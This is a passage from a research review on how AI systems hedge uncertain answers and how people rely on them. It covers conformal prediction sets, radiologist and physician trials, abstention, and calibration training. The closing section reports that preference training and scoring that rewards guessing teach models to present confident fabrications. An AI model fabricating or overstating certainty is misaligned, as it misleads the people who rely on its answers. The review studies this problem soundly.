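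The low-probability highlights tended to fall where code can branch in many directions, such as the start of a function, a comparison sign or a new variable name. They missed plain mistakes, including a keyword that doesn't exist in Python. Programmers soon learned to ignore them, keeping 74% of the pieces highlighted for low probability and 77% of the same pieces when nothing was highlighted. When the highlights marked likely edits instead, programmers kept 35% of the highlighted pieces, compared with 54% of the same pieces without highlights.

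Readers responded to marks that pointed to real errors and disregarded those that didn't, which is encouraging. This also helps explain why the red highlights worked in the car-buying experiment, although they too came from the model's probabilities. Those highlights appeared only on measurements. There are few ways to write a number such as a car's cargo space, so a low probability there probably reflects uncertainty about the fact rather than about the wording.

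Vasconcelos and colleagues could mark likely edits because people had already corrected the same code, whereas a real product would have to predict them. Marks that work well could also lead people to neglect the unmarked code. Programmers left 87% of the unhighlighted code unchanged when likely edits were highlighted, compared with 79% of all code when nothing was. Much of that difference reflects where the errors were, but on one task, the highlighted fix passed every test and still failed in a rare case the tests didn't cover.

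### "The data are noisy" and "the system lacks knowledge"

A hedge can also include the reason for the uncertainty. An AI that estimates the price of a house may be unsure because similar houses sell for very different amounts, or because it has data on few houses like this one. Statisticians call the first aleatoric uncertainty and the second epistemic uncertainty.

An AI may give a 70% chance because the outcome is noisy or because it lacks knowledge. The reason makes no difference to a single bet, but it does affect whether to seek advice elsewhere. If the outcome is noisy, everyone else will struggle to predict it too, and the reader gains little by asking them. If the AI lacks knowledge, someone else may have it, so an ideal reader with a well-informed friend would turn to the friend more readily.

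Holstein, Böcking and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing the Unknown*, tested whether people make this distinction. In each of two experiments, 80 participants estimated house prices, saw an AI's price range, and estimated again. A tutorial explained the cause of the uncertainty, and participants had to pass a quiz on it to continue.

In the first experiment, half the participants read that the uncertainty came from noisy data, and half read that it came from limited knowledge. Both groups gave the advice less weight as the range widened. The researchers' model implies that someone whose first estimate lay outside the range would give the advice a weight of nearly 0.9 if the range was very narrow. With the widest range, the weight would be about 0.57 if the cause was noisy data and 0.42 if it was limited knowledge. That difference is in the direction expected of an ideal reader, but it was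 not statistically significant.

Whether the person's own estimate fell inside the AI's range mattered much more. People whose estimates fell inside it revised them far less, presumably because they took the range as confirmation. A very wide range will contain almost any estimate, so a vague AI can leave people feeling that it agrees with them.

In the second experiment, everyone saw a range, and half also saw how much of the uncertainty came from each of two causes, on a scale from very low to very high. The split made no significant difference to the average weight people gave the advice (0.45, compared with 0.48 without it). When the uncertainty from both causes was very high, people ignored the advice completely in more than half of the responses. An exploratory analysis suggested that people rejected very uncertain advice outright more often when they saw the uncertainty split by cause,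 perhaps because two warnings seem worse than one even when they add up to the same range.

Asrzad, Tripathi and Li (2026), in *More Than Confidence Scores*, did find a difference, but in the opposite direction. Their 240 participants predicted health insurance costs with an AI's help. They relied on the AI less when its uncertainty was explained as either randomness in the data or limits to the model's knowledge than when it expressed no uncertainty. The randomness explanation reduced reliance more.

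One possible reason is that "randomness in the data" sounds like a fault in the data, which would make the whole prediction suspect. Another is that people may see less point in following any prediction of something random. One result was null and the other ran against the ideal, so there is little evidence that stating the cause helps people choose a better fallback. Neither experiment gave people a better-informed source to turn to, though the distinction should be most useful when they have one.

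### Sets of possible answers

An AI can hedge by listing every answer it considers plausible, instead of giving one answer and a degree of doubt. A doctor does this when they say a rash is either eczema or psoriasis. A longer list expresses more doubt, and readers don't have to interpret a word or a percentage.

A method called conformal prediction produces lists of options that include the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90%. It works with any model that assigns probabilities to a fixed set of options.

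1. Take some questions with known answers that the model has not trained on, say 99 of them.
2. Score each question as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer. A high score means that the truth surprised the model.
3. Sort the scores and find the 90th smallest. Suppose it is 0.8.
4. For a new question, list every option whose score would be 0.8 or less, meaning every option with a probability of at least 20%.

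If the model gives a photograph of a dog a 70% chance of being a husky, 25% of being a malamute and 5% of being a wolf, the list is "husky or malamute". If it gives a 97% chance of a husky, the list is just "husky".

The guarantee comes from counting. If the new question is of the same kind as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100. It therefore has a 90 in 100 chance of being no higher than the 90th smallest of the old scores, in which case the truth is on the list. In general, with $n$ old questions and a tolerated error rate of $\alpha$, the cut-off is the score in position

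$$\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$$

where the brackets mean rounding up. The model's probabilities don't have to be calibrated. If they are poor, the lists get longer, but they still contain the truth as often as promised.

Readers can also misunderstand the promise that 90% of lists contain the right answer. That rate is an average over all questions and may not hold for the list in front of them. Suppose that 60 lists out of 100 have a single entry and 57 of those are right, while 33 of the 40 longer lists contain the right answer. The overall rate is 90%, but it is 95% for the single-entry lists and under 83% for the longer ones.

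In *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making*, Cresswell and colleagues (2024) ran a preregistered randomised experiment on such lists. People made more accurate decisions with conformal sets than with fixed-size sets that had the same guaranteed rate of including the correct answer. The advantage probably came from the varying length, which narrows the choice on easy questions and signals which questions are hard.

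Designers also have to decide whether people may choose an answer that isn't on the list. In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) found that their 2,751 participants did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could choose any answer. This fits the fact-checking experiment, where people lost accuracy by overruling the AI when its confidence was fairly high.

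The restriction hurts anyone who already knew an answer that the list leaves out. Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024), in *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets*, call this harm and propose a way to build lists that keep it below a chosen rate. Suppose a person working alone would get 70 of 100 questions right, and would be equally accurate whether or not the list contains the right answer. If 10 lists omit the right answer, the restriction turns 7 right answers into wrong ones. To break even, the person must get 70 of the other 90 questions right, instead of the 63 they would get alone. If the lists raise their accuracy on those 90 questions to 85%, they average 76.5 right answers out of 100, which is 6.5 more than they would get alone, but they still make 7 mistakes that they would have avoided without the lists.

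If people could choose answers outside the list, they would get some of those 7 right, but they could also choose wrong answers in the 90 cases where the list contains the right one. A chatbot can't stop its user from choosing something else, so the better results found when people had to choose from the list may not apply to chatbots.

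## Whether the results hold for professionals and repeated use

Most participants in the experiments so far were paid online volunteers who spent one short session on questions outside their field. Professionals usually have a better fallback, so they lose less by setting hedged advice aside. But they may also be more confident in their own judgment, and therefore more likely to reject good advice. Someone who uses the same AI every day might learn how well its hedges predict its mistakes, or might stop noticing them.

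### Radiologists who saw an AI's probabilities

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of past patients at Stanford's hospitals. The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier that gives a probability for each of several conditions. Before starting, the radiologists read about its accuracy and saw its output for 50 example patients.

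The radiologists always saw the X-ray. The researchers varied whether the radiologists also saw the AI's probabilities, and whether they saw the patient's clinical history, such as the doctor's notes and laboratory results. The AI never used this history. The radiologists gave their own probability for each condition and said whether it needed treatment or follow-up. Many of these conditions have no definitive test, so the researchers compared the answers with the average judgement of five experienced chest specialists.

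The experiment had three versions. In the first, 159 radiologists assessed different patients under each of the four combinations of information. In the second, 33 radiologists assessed the same 60 patients under all four combinations, in sessions at least two weeks apart so they would forget the AI's earlier predictions. In the third, the remaining 35 assessed 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. The second and third versions show how a radiologist's assessment of the same patient changes with the AI's advice.

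The AI separated patients with and without a condition better than 78% of the radiologists did, with a discrimination score of 0.85. An ideal combination of its predictions with a radiologist's would have scored 0.88. Yet seeing the AI's probabilities did not make the radiologists more accurate on average, even though it narrowed the gap between their probabilities and the AI's by 18%. Seeing the clinical history did bring their probabilities 4% closer to the specialists' verdict.

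The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the AI's prediction made radiologists more accurate when the AI gave a condition less than a 20% chance, but less accurate when its probability was in the middle of the scale. In those middle cases, seeing the prediction also led them to make more wrong decisions about treatment. In the fact-checking experiment, by contrast, an AI's uncertain probabilities added almost nothing to what people could find out for themselves.

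### Counting the same evidence twice

The researchers tested several models of how radiologists combined the AI's probability with their own view. In the model that fitted best, they behaved roughly as if

$$\text{final odds} = \left(\frac{\text{AI's odds}}{\text{base-rate odds}}\right)^{0.26} \times (\text{own odds})^{0.88}$$

The base-rate odds are the odds that a typical patient has the condition, before anyone looks at the X-ray, so the first term measures how far the AI's prediction departs from those odds. For independent evidence, both exponents should again be 1, so the radiologists gave the AI far too little weight and their own evidence about the right weight.

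The AI's advice did harm because of correlation neglect, which here meant treating the AI's assessment as independent of one's own when both relied on the same X-ray. Giving the AI too little weight can't explain the harm, because someone who moves in the right direction but not far enough still gets closer to the right answer.

Suppose one patient in ten has a condition, and a radiologist and the AI each put a patient's chance at 30% because of the same shadow on the image. The right answer is still 30%. But a radiologist who treats the AI's 30% as new evidence will raise their estimate, because 30% is well above the base rate. By the formula, they end at about 40%. Radiologists in the data also made this kind of error. When the AI's probability was between 20% and 60%, those who saw it raised their own probabilities on average, although an ideal reasoner would have lowered theirs.

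The radiologists took the uncertain advice as extra support for a diagnosis they had already considered, rather than dropping it or following it outright. Agarwal and colleagues calculated that the best arrangement would leave most cases either to the AI alone or to a radiologist who doesn't see its prediction, with few going to a radiologist who has the AI's help. Many more would go to radiologists with AI help if they correctly combined its predictions with their own judgment. In this setting, withholding uncertain advice would probably have been better than showing it, even to people with years of training.

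The experiment doesn't show that flat verdicts would have worked better, because no participant saw one. A bonus for accuracy made no significant difference. The AI's predictions also helped 48% of the radiologists improve on average.

*Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026) used the same data to examine who gained most from the AI. Across 15 conditions, average accuracy was 90.1% without the AI and 90.6% with it. Radiologists who were less accurate alone gained more than others whose confidence was equally well calibrated. Gains were also larger for radiologists whose confidence better matched their accuracy, when compared with others who were equally accurate alone. An earlier experiment with online participants found the same two patterns, so they seem to carry over to professionals. The differences are small, at 0.5 to 0.7 percentage points for each standard deviation,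 and they don't prove that teaching radiologists to judge themselves better would help.

### Doctors and displayed uncertainty

Experience gives some protection against decisive advice that is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. The first ten suggestions were right, which built trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists' accuracy fell from 82.3% to 45.5%. Automation bias therefore affects professionals as well as students and online volunteers, though people may trust a new tool more than one whose errors they have come to know.

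Few clinical studies have tested whether hedging helps. The review *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* found two that showed clinicians how certain the AI was. In one, this improved diagnosis overall, but clinicians did worse when the AI was highly certain. The other found that when the AI was unsure, explanations of its advice helped experts but not non-experts.

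Jaki, Jussupow and Benlian (2025), in *Uncertainty-Awareness in AI-Augmented Decision-Making*, gave 101 healthcare professionals and advanced medical students diagnostic recommendations from an AI. The recommendations came with no information about uncertainty, a moderate amount or a large amount. Both amounts gave participants a more accurate understanding of the AI and improved the mental effort the task took, and these changes were linked to more appropriate reliance. The larger amount didn't make the AI seem more transparent, and the researchers concluded that a moderate amount works best. This fits the fact-checking experiment, where three levels of probability worked as well as exact figures. The links to reliance are correlations, so they are weaker evidence than a direct comparison of diagnoses.

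The 2026 randomised trial *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* tested warnings about ChatGPT-5.1 on 72 physicians with training in AI. The physicians worked through six written cases and could consult the chatbot's recommendations. The researchers had planted serious errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Half of the physicians saw only the recommendations. The other half also read how accurate ChatGPT was on a benchmark, and saw an accuracy rating and a coloured traffic light for each case. Blinded reviewers scored the reasoning of physicians who saw the warnings 7.6 percentage points higher, with a confidence interval from 1.4 to 13.9.

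The ratings came from three language models of different families, not from ChatGPT's own confidence. The trial used professionals and realistic cases, and it supports the view that warnings help people decide better. But the physicians saw the benchmark figure and the case ratings together, so the trial can't separate their effects. The error rate of one half also favours warnings, as it did in the medical experiment.

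Experts can agree with an AI's mistakes even when they see an uncertainty score. In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five medical experts classified images of blood cells and saw an uncertainty score with each of the AI's predictions. They agreed with a wrong prediction in 12 of 30 responses. All five saw the scores, so they might have agreed more often without them.

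Physicians also respond to signs of reliability other than expressed confidence, such as citations. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered 70.8% of questions correctly alone and 82.6% with a language model. When a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer 92% of the time if the advice had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. Citations also made physicians accept correct advice more often, 77% of the time instead of 34%. A hedge may have to compete with an impressive citation, much as hedges competed with long explanations in the experiments on what readers think models know.

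### Numbers and words in national security

Intelligence analysts have long argued over whether to give officials probabilities in words or in numbers. Some worry that the false precision of numbers encourages officials to take risks or decide too soon. *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser, 2017) tested this with online participants and with 407 officials at two US military colleges, most of them officers around the rank of colonel.

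Participants read about a proposal to rescue hostages, carry out a drone strike or aid local security forces. Some read the probabilities in words and others in percentages. In one version of the rescue, for example, analysts thought it "likely" that the hostages were at the suspected site, or put the chance at 65%. Participants then used seven-point scales to rate their support for acting and for waiting for more information.

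Numbers made people more cautious. Among online participants, average support for acting was 0.45 points lower with numbers than with words. Among the 208 officials who read all three scenarios, it was only 0.10 points lower, a difference that could be due to chance. The other 199 officials read only the rescue with middling odds, and their average support was 5.33 with words and 4.52 with numbers. For that version, the 208 officials showed a similar drop of 0.92 points. Numbers therefore seem to matter most when the case for acting is neither strong nor weak.

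The officials who read only about the rescue were also more willing to wait for information when they saw numbers (an average rating of 4.11) than when they saw words (3.14). People who saw numbers were no less confident in their decisions, so confusion probably doesn't explain the result. Some who saw words may have taken "likely" to mean more than 65%.

These results support the idea that a clear hedge leads people to check, and they suggest that experienced officials and online volunteers react to it similarly. But waiting isn't always right, and the scenarios had no correct answer to judge it against. Participants could also only say that they wanted more information, not go and get it.

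When participants had to estimate probabilities themselves, numbers increased overconfidence, especially among people who were poor at the task. Brief training may help. Friedman (2025) reports in *The World is More Uncertain Than You Think* that two minutes of training significantly improved judgements of uncertainty in a study of 1,894 national security officials.

### An AI that sometimes gives no advice

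Professionals who use decision aids every day often stop paying attention to them, partly because weighing each piece of advice takes effort. An AI might therefore keep their attention by giving less advice. *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance*, a paper from October 2026, tested this idea with 455 online participants who made eight personal finance decisions, such as choosing a credit card or planning for retirement.

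Each decision had four or five options, of which two were equally good. Participants chose one, saw the AI's message and could then change their answer. For one group, the AI gave advice every time. For the other, it displayed "No advice available" on two of decisions three to six. The researchers had told this group in advance that the AI would advise only when its input was likely to be useful. Participants never learned whether their answers were right.

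On the last two decisions, the AI always recommended a good option that the participant hadn't chosen. The table shows how often people switched to it. "Experts" are the 30% of participants who rated their own financial skill highest.

| Group | AI that always advised | AI that sometimes abstained |
|---|---|---|
| Self-rated experts | 38.2% | 53.3% |
| Everyone else | 73.4% | 68.1% |

The difference between the two groups' reactions was statistically significant, though the fall among the non-experts, taken alone, could be due to chance. How expert participants thought they were predicted their reactions, but their actual accuracy did not.

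Among the self-rated experts, abstention seems to have prevented a decline in acceptance of the AI's advice rather than made them more receptive to it. Among those whose first answer was wrong, acceptance was similar at the start (57% with constant advice and 61% with the abstaining AI). Later it fell to 41% with constant advice but was 67% with the abstaining AI. These figures come from only 182 responses.

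The researchers think abstention helped because self-rated experts spent less effort reconciling the AI's advice with their own opinions. On a five-point scale, the experts rated the mental burden at 2.64 with constant advice and 2.14 with abstention. Other participants rated it at 2.81 in both conditions, perhaps because they had to make hard decisions without help when the AI abstained.

Better advice can't explain the difference, because the researchers chose the abstentions at random and made sure that all the advice was sound in both conditions. A real AI would abstain when it was likely to be wrong, so its remaining advice would be better, and people might accept more of it for that reason alone. Abstention also didn't make the experts more confident in the AI's recommendations.

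This doesn't prove that effort was the cause. Instead of the two abstentions, the group with constant advice received a recommendation to choose the other good option, which was useless to anyone who had already chosen well. Those participants may have grown tired of pointless disagreement, although how many disagreements they saw didn't predict how much advice they accepted later. The researchers also measured effort only after all the decisions. They estimated that lower effort accounted for only about 2.3 points of the 15.1-percentage-point rise in acceptance among the experts.

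The advice was always sound, so accepting more of it couldn't hurt anyone. With an AI that makes mistakes, the same openness could lead experts to follow wrong advice. The results also complicate the finding that people dislike refusals. A refusal may disappoint people at the time but still make them more willing to listen to the next answer, if they know the subject or think they do. However, the participants weren't practising professionals, and the session lasted only about 15 minutes.

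### Gig drivers over two weeks

Field evidence on hedges is scarce. In *Missing Pieces*, Chen, Sadeh and colleagues (2024) gave 51 drivers for services such as Uber and DoorDash a tool that recommended when to work and estimated what they would earn. The drivers used it on seven working days within two weeks, with their own income at stake. The tool based its estimates on average past earnings of drivers in the same city for each hour of the week.

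The tool had four versions. The basic one gave a single estimate of the week's earnings, and the second gave an estimate for each day. The third added a pessimistic and an optimistic figure to the weekly estimate. Historically, only one driver in ten had earned less than the pessimistic figure or more than the optimistic one. The fourth gave the same range in more cautious words, replacing "it is estimated that you will earn" with a statement about what a driver following the schedule would earn "on average".

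Drivers who saw ranges trusted the tool more, although the researchers had expected ranges to lower trust by drawing attention to possible errors. The cautious wording and the daily estimates made drivers more willing to keep relying on the tool even when they didn't trust it much. These results agree with the experiments on sports forecasts, where adding a range made people slightly more likely to choose the adviser's forecast.

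Trust also depended on results. In the researchers' model, initial trust was about 3.7 out of 5 when drivers felt that their earnings had at least matched the estimate, and 3.2 when they felt they had earned less. Drivers reported earning about the same as the estimate or more on 72% of the days they rated. The hedges might have made more difference if the tool had been less accurate, because a range prepares people for disappointment.

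The study can't show whether hedges led to better schedules. Chen and colleagues counted drivers as relying on the tool if they planned to keep using it and completed the next day's survey, whether or not they worked the recommended hours. The study was also too small and short to detect a slow loss of users, since each version started with about 13 drivers and only 33 of the 51 completed all seven days.

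### Gaps in the evidence

In these studies, only the drivers made decisions that affected their own working lives. The radiologists read old X-rays and the officials judged invented missions, so their mistakes could not harm anyone. A doctor who may have to defend a missed diagnosis in court might respond to "I'm not sure" by ordering another test, which would make the hedged advice safer for the patient but more expensive.

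None of these studies gave professionals a choice between an AI that hedges and one that sounds more confident, so whether they would turn to the more confident source is untested, as it is for everyone else. The clinical studies also used scores, colours and probabilities, not the first-person wording that reduced reliance in the medical experiment with online participants. A physician might take "I'm not sure, but" from a chatbot as ordinary professional caution, or as a reason to stop using it.

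According to its registration, *Transforming Clinical Decision Support Systems*, a planned trial at the University of California, San Francisco, will ask about 100 clinicians to diagnose patients with chest pain or breathlessness from written cases. They will see an AI's probabilities with or without a 95% confidence interval, and half of the predictions will be deliberately misleading. The trial should show whether intervals help clinicians recover from bad advice, but each clinician will see only eight cases, so it can't show what they learn from months of use.

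Long-term effects on skill are also unknown. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* found that young pathologists were the most likely to rely too much on an AI, and recommends showing them its confidence. Trainees might learn faster if they examine a slide more carefully whenever the AI's confidence is low, but if they examine slides carefully only then, they might never learn to recognise the mistakes it makes with high confidence. The paper calls for a long-term study of how confidence scores affect training.

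## How a model should hedge and how to test it

Developers have to decide how their models should hedge before long-term studies are done. A model could always answer without hedging, or always state a probability. It could hedge only when its confidence falls below a threshold, or express one of three levels of confidence. It could also withhold doubtful answers, or give its best answer along with the reason for doubt and a check that would settle it.

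### One medication question under six policies

Someone who takes a blood pressure drug asks a chatbot whether they can also take a cold remedy. The model's best answer is yes, with 90% confidence. The uncertainty remains because the person hasn't said which version of the remedy they have, and some versions contain a decongestant, which can raise blood pressure.

To compare the policies, suppose that 100 people ask questions like this and the model's best answer is always yes. The model is well calibrated, and its confidence is 99% for 70 people, 90% for 20 and 60% for 10. Taking an unsafe remedy is a loss of 100 units, going without a remedy is a loss of 5, and asking a pharmacist, which always settles the question, is a loss of 2. The table shows the average loss per person for each choice.

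| Model's confidence | Take the remedy | Ask a pharmacist first | Go without |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 1 | 2.05 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 2.5 | 5 |
| 60% | 40 | 4 | 5 |

People should therefore take the remedy when the model is 99% sure and otherwise ask. The next table assumes that they take it after a flat yes, respond ideally to hedges, and go without it if the model won't answer.

| Policy | Reply at 90% confidence | Total cost for 100 people |
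|---|---|---|
| Always flat | "Yes, you can take it." | 670 |
| Always a probability | "There is a 90% chance that it's safe." | 160 |
| Hedge below 98% | "I'm not sure, but it seems safe." | 160 |
| Three levels | "Probably." | 160 |
| Abstain below 98% | "I can't answer that." | 220 |
| Reason and check | "Probably, but some versions contain a decongestant. Check the label or ask a pharmacist." | 130 |

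People often overrule a model that is right more often than they are, which is the best argument for flat answers. But a flat yes gives no warning to the 30 people who ought to check, and they bear 600 of the 670 units.

A probability lets people decide how much certainty they need based on what they have at stake, so someone with severe heart disease can demand more than a healthy person. This works only if the number is accurate and people know how to use it. If people treated 90% as safe enough, the total cost would rise from 160 to 310. A model that reports at least 90% for nearly every answer, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in one test, would do little to help people tell which answers are more reliable.

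Hedging below a threshold keeps warnings rare enough to stand out. If every answer carried a warning and everyone responded by asking a pharmacist, the cost would be about 234. The difficulty is where to put the threshold. Write $H$ for the cost of acting on a wrong answer, $W$ for the cost of going without and $C$ for the cost of checking. At confidence $p$, acting costs $H(1-p)$ on average and checking costs $C + W(1-p)$, so checking is better when

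$$p < 1 - \frac{C}{H - W}$$

With the numbers above, the threshold is about 98%. If the loss from an unsafe remedy were only 10 units, the threshold would be 60%. A model that used an 80% threshold for every subject would answer yes to the 20 people for whom its confidence is 90%, and the total loss would again be 310. A model therefore has to estimate the stakes as well as its own accuracy, and it often has little information about the person asking.

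Three levels are easier for both the model and the reader than exact percentages, and they helped people just as much in the fact-checking experiment. But the boundaries between levels create the same problem as a threshold, because a "yes" for everything above 85% would also cost 310.

Abstention makes sense when a wrong answer could do great harm and the person has a better source. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) object in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that abstention gives people neither the plausible answers nor their likelihoods. In this example, the cost would fall to 160 if everyone who got no answer asked a pharmacist, but rise to 670 if they all took the remedy anyway. Abstention can also make people who doubt their own expertise less willing to accept later advice.

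Saying why the model is unsure and what to check gives the lowest total loss here because it makes checking easier. The calculation assumes that reading the label settles the question and counts as a loss of 1 unit instead of 2. But the reply takes longer to read, and the model has to know why it is unsure. A wrong reason could send someone to check the wrong thing.

In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this type. It marked doubtful details in long AI answers, explained how each might be wrong and suggested a way to check it. Eighteen participants checked one answer with the system and another with labels of low, medium or high confidence. They could make five checks on each.

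Participants took an average of 22.3 minutes to finish with U-Lens and 28.8 with the labels. They wasted an average of 0.13 checks on correct details with U-Lens and 1.75 with the labels. Their judgements about what they checked were right 72.5% of the time with U-Lens and 62.5% with the labels, but this difference was not statistically significant. They followed the system's main suggestion for how to check in 43 of 90 cases, and often chose their own method instead.

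U-Lens also pointed to real errors much more precisely than the labels did, so the experiment can't show how much the reasons and suggested checks contributed. Some participants admitted to reading unmarked text less carefully, and one said there was "no way" they would verify a sentence U-Lens had left unmarked.

For consequential questions that the user can look into, a model should probably default to giving its best answer, a reason for it, and a way to check it. This gives people a better fallback than their own opinion, which none of the other policies does directly. For a question nobody can check, such as who will win an election, a probability is more useful.

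### Training on what readers conclude

Developers can also train a model on how its wording affects readers. Band and colleagues call a model linguistically calibrated if its text lets readers make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

They trained Llama 2 7B, a small open model, in two steps. First, they had it write several paragraphs on each topic. Another language model summarised these into one paragraph, with confidence based on how often each claim appeared, and the researchers trained Llama to write such summaries directly. In the second step, a simulated reader used the model's paragraph to assign probabilities to possible answers to a question. The model then earned a reward of

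$$R = \log(\text{probability the reader gives to the right answer})$$

This reward favours honesty. Suppose the model's best answer has a 60% chance of being right and there is one alternative. If the model's wording leads the reader to put that chance at 60%, the average reward is 0.6 log 0.6 + 0.4 log 0.4, or about −0.67. If it leads the reader to put it at 90%, the average falls to about −0.98, because the heavy penalty for a confident mistake outweighs the gain on right answers.

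After training, the model wrote that the book in which a boy hides in a ship's apple barrel had a 75% chance of being *Treasure Island* and a 15% chance of being *The Wonderful Wizard of Oz*. Band and colleagues then asked people to answer trivia questions using the model's paragraphs.

| What people read | Accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Text from a model trained to be factual | 59.6% | 0.404 |
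| Text after the first step | 57.4% | 0.163 |
| Text after both steps | 60.1% | 0.116 |

People's forecasts became far better calibrated, but they didn't answer more questions correctly. Most of the improvement came in the first step, before the model was rewarded for its effect on readers. The researchers told people to ignore what they already knew, so the experiment can't show whether calibrated text helps people decide when to use their own judgement.

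Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *LACIE*, trained models against a simulated listener that accepts or rejects each answer. A small model, Mistral-7B, wrote ten replies to each of 10,000 trivia questions. The listener, another copy of Mistral-7B, saw each reply with the answer itself blanked out, so it had to judge mainly by how confident the reply sounded. The researchers ranked the outcomes as follows:

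$$\text{right, accepted} = \text{wrong, rejected} > \text{right, rejected} > \text{wrong, accepted}$$

They then trained the model to produce replies with better outcomes more often and those with worse outcomes less often. This should make it sound sure when it is right and unsure when it is wrong. Accepting a wrong answer ranks as the worst outcome, which suits a risky medical question better than one on which the person has only a poor guess of their own. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues acknowledge that this caution may not suit every use.

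Five people then judged the model's replies to 100 trivia questions before and after training. The table leaves out questions whose answers the judges already knew.

| Outcome | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer accepted | 31 | 30 |
| Wrong answer accepted | 32 | 17 |
| Right answer rejected | 6 | 7 |
| Questions in total | 79 | 78 |

People accepted about half as many wrong answers but almost as many right ones. In a separate automatic test, the model gave no answer to about 25% of questions after training, up from less than 1% before, so some of the improvement probably came from not answering rather than from better hedging. The trained model could also sound rude when it was sure. For example, it added "Duh" to its correct answer about the month Pearl Harbor was attacked.

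Later work has raised doubts about simulated readers. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write short hints for people judging whether a person or an AI had written a text. They first built a simulator of human decisions from 21,263 judgements by 2,452 people. They then rewarded the model more when the simulator predicted that a hint would lead people to the right answer.

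In the final test of 1,277 people, accuracy was 63.8% with these hints and 50.2% without any. When the researchers instead built the simulator from an AI's imitation of human judgements, accuracy was only 55.2%. The AI was a poor stand-in for people who can't recognise AI writing, since it had judged 76.4% of texts correctly, while real people given the same sort of hints had managed 51.3%.

Shu and colleagues studied hints rather than hedges. The hints may have worked largely by conveying the model's opinion, since 81% of those for AI-written texts pointed to features associated with AI writing. The experiment didn't compare them with a plain verdict. Still, the result suggests that developers who train a model's hedges should use data on what readers do with them. Much research doesn't involve readers. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026), for example, trains a model to report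 its uncertainty but measures success with automatic scores such as calibration error and discrimination.

### Adapting to the user's trust

A person who trusts the AI too much may need a stronger hedge than one who trusts it too little. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) tested an assistant that adapts to how much the user trusts it. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients from written symptoms, 30 problems each. On each problem, they answered alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and answered again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI.

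Trust affected how doctors used the next piece of advice. They accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% when it was higher.

The adaptive assistant gave reasons for its answer when trust was low and reasons against it when trust was high. This reduced over- and underreliance by up to 38% and improved accuracy by up to 20%. Forcing people to pause when their trust was high also reduced overreliance, but pausing didn't help when trust was low.

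This would be hard to copy in a chatbot. Participants reported their trust after every problem, and the researchers couldn't accurately predict very high or low trust from behaviour alone. Participants also saw the right answer each time, so they could base their trust on how often the AI was right. And if a user distrusts an AI because it is often wrong, extra arguments for its answers could do harm.

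### Incentives to sound certain

Some training methods make good hedging harder to achieve. Many developers train models on human preferences, and people who vote on chatbot answers tend to favour confident ones. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) warns that rewarding confidence and detail over accuracy teaches models to produce detailed fabrications. What people prefer may also differ from what helps them. Shu and colleagues trained another version of their model on 18,891 human preferences between hints. People who saw its hints were at least eight points less accurate than people who saw hints from the version trained on decisions.

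Tests create a similar incentive. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) examined ten popular tests of language models and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, but under its instructions an answer containing falsehoods could still score higher. When a right answer earns one point and anything else earns nothing, even a guess with a 1% chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

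Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence is above a threshold $t$. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points. At confidence $p$, the expected score for answering is

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when $p > t$. At a threshold of 50%, a wrong answer costs 1 point. At 75% it costs 3 (the paper prints 2, but the formula gives 3), and at 90% it costs 9.

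Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 out of 100 questions and has a 25% chance of guessing each of the others correctly. The table shows its expected score.

| Cost of a wrong answer | Guesses when unsure | Says "I don't know" when unsure |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 70 | 60 |
| 1 point (threshold 50%) | 40 | 60 |
| 3 points (threshold 75%) | −20 | 60 |

Some school exams, including older versions of the American SAT, have used such penalties. Kalai and colleagues want to add them to the tests that developers already compete on, because a separate test of honesty would have little influence when so many others reward guessing. They also want each question to state its threshold, so that a model can adjust to it instead of having to infer how cautious to be.

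The threshold can also represent the user's fallback. If that fallback is right a share $f$ of the time, following the model's answer helps only when $p > f$. Setting $t = f$ makes the proposed scoring reward the model for answering only in those cases. The threshold should therefore be higher when testing a model that advises specialists than one that advises beginners, if mistakes are equally harmful to both groups.

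This scoring rewards a model for abstaining at the right times, but not for hedging. A grader that checks only whether the answer is right gives "I'm not sure, but it's Paris" the same mark as "It's Paris". To reward informative hedges, a test has to score the confidence an answer conveys, as the reward in linguistic calibration does.

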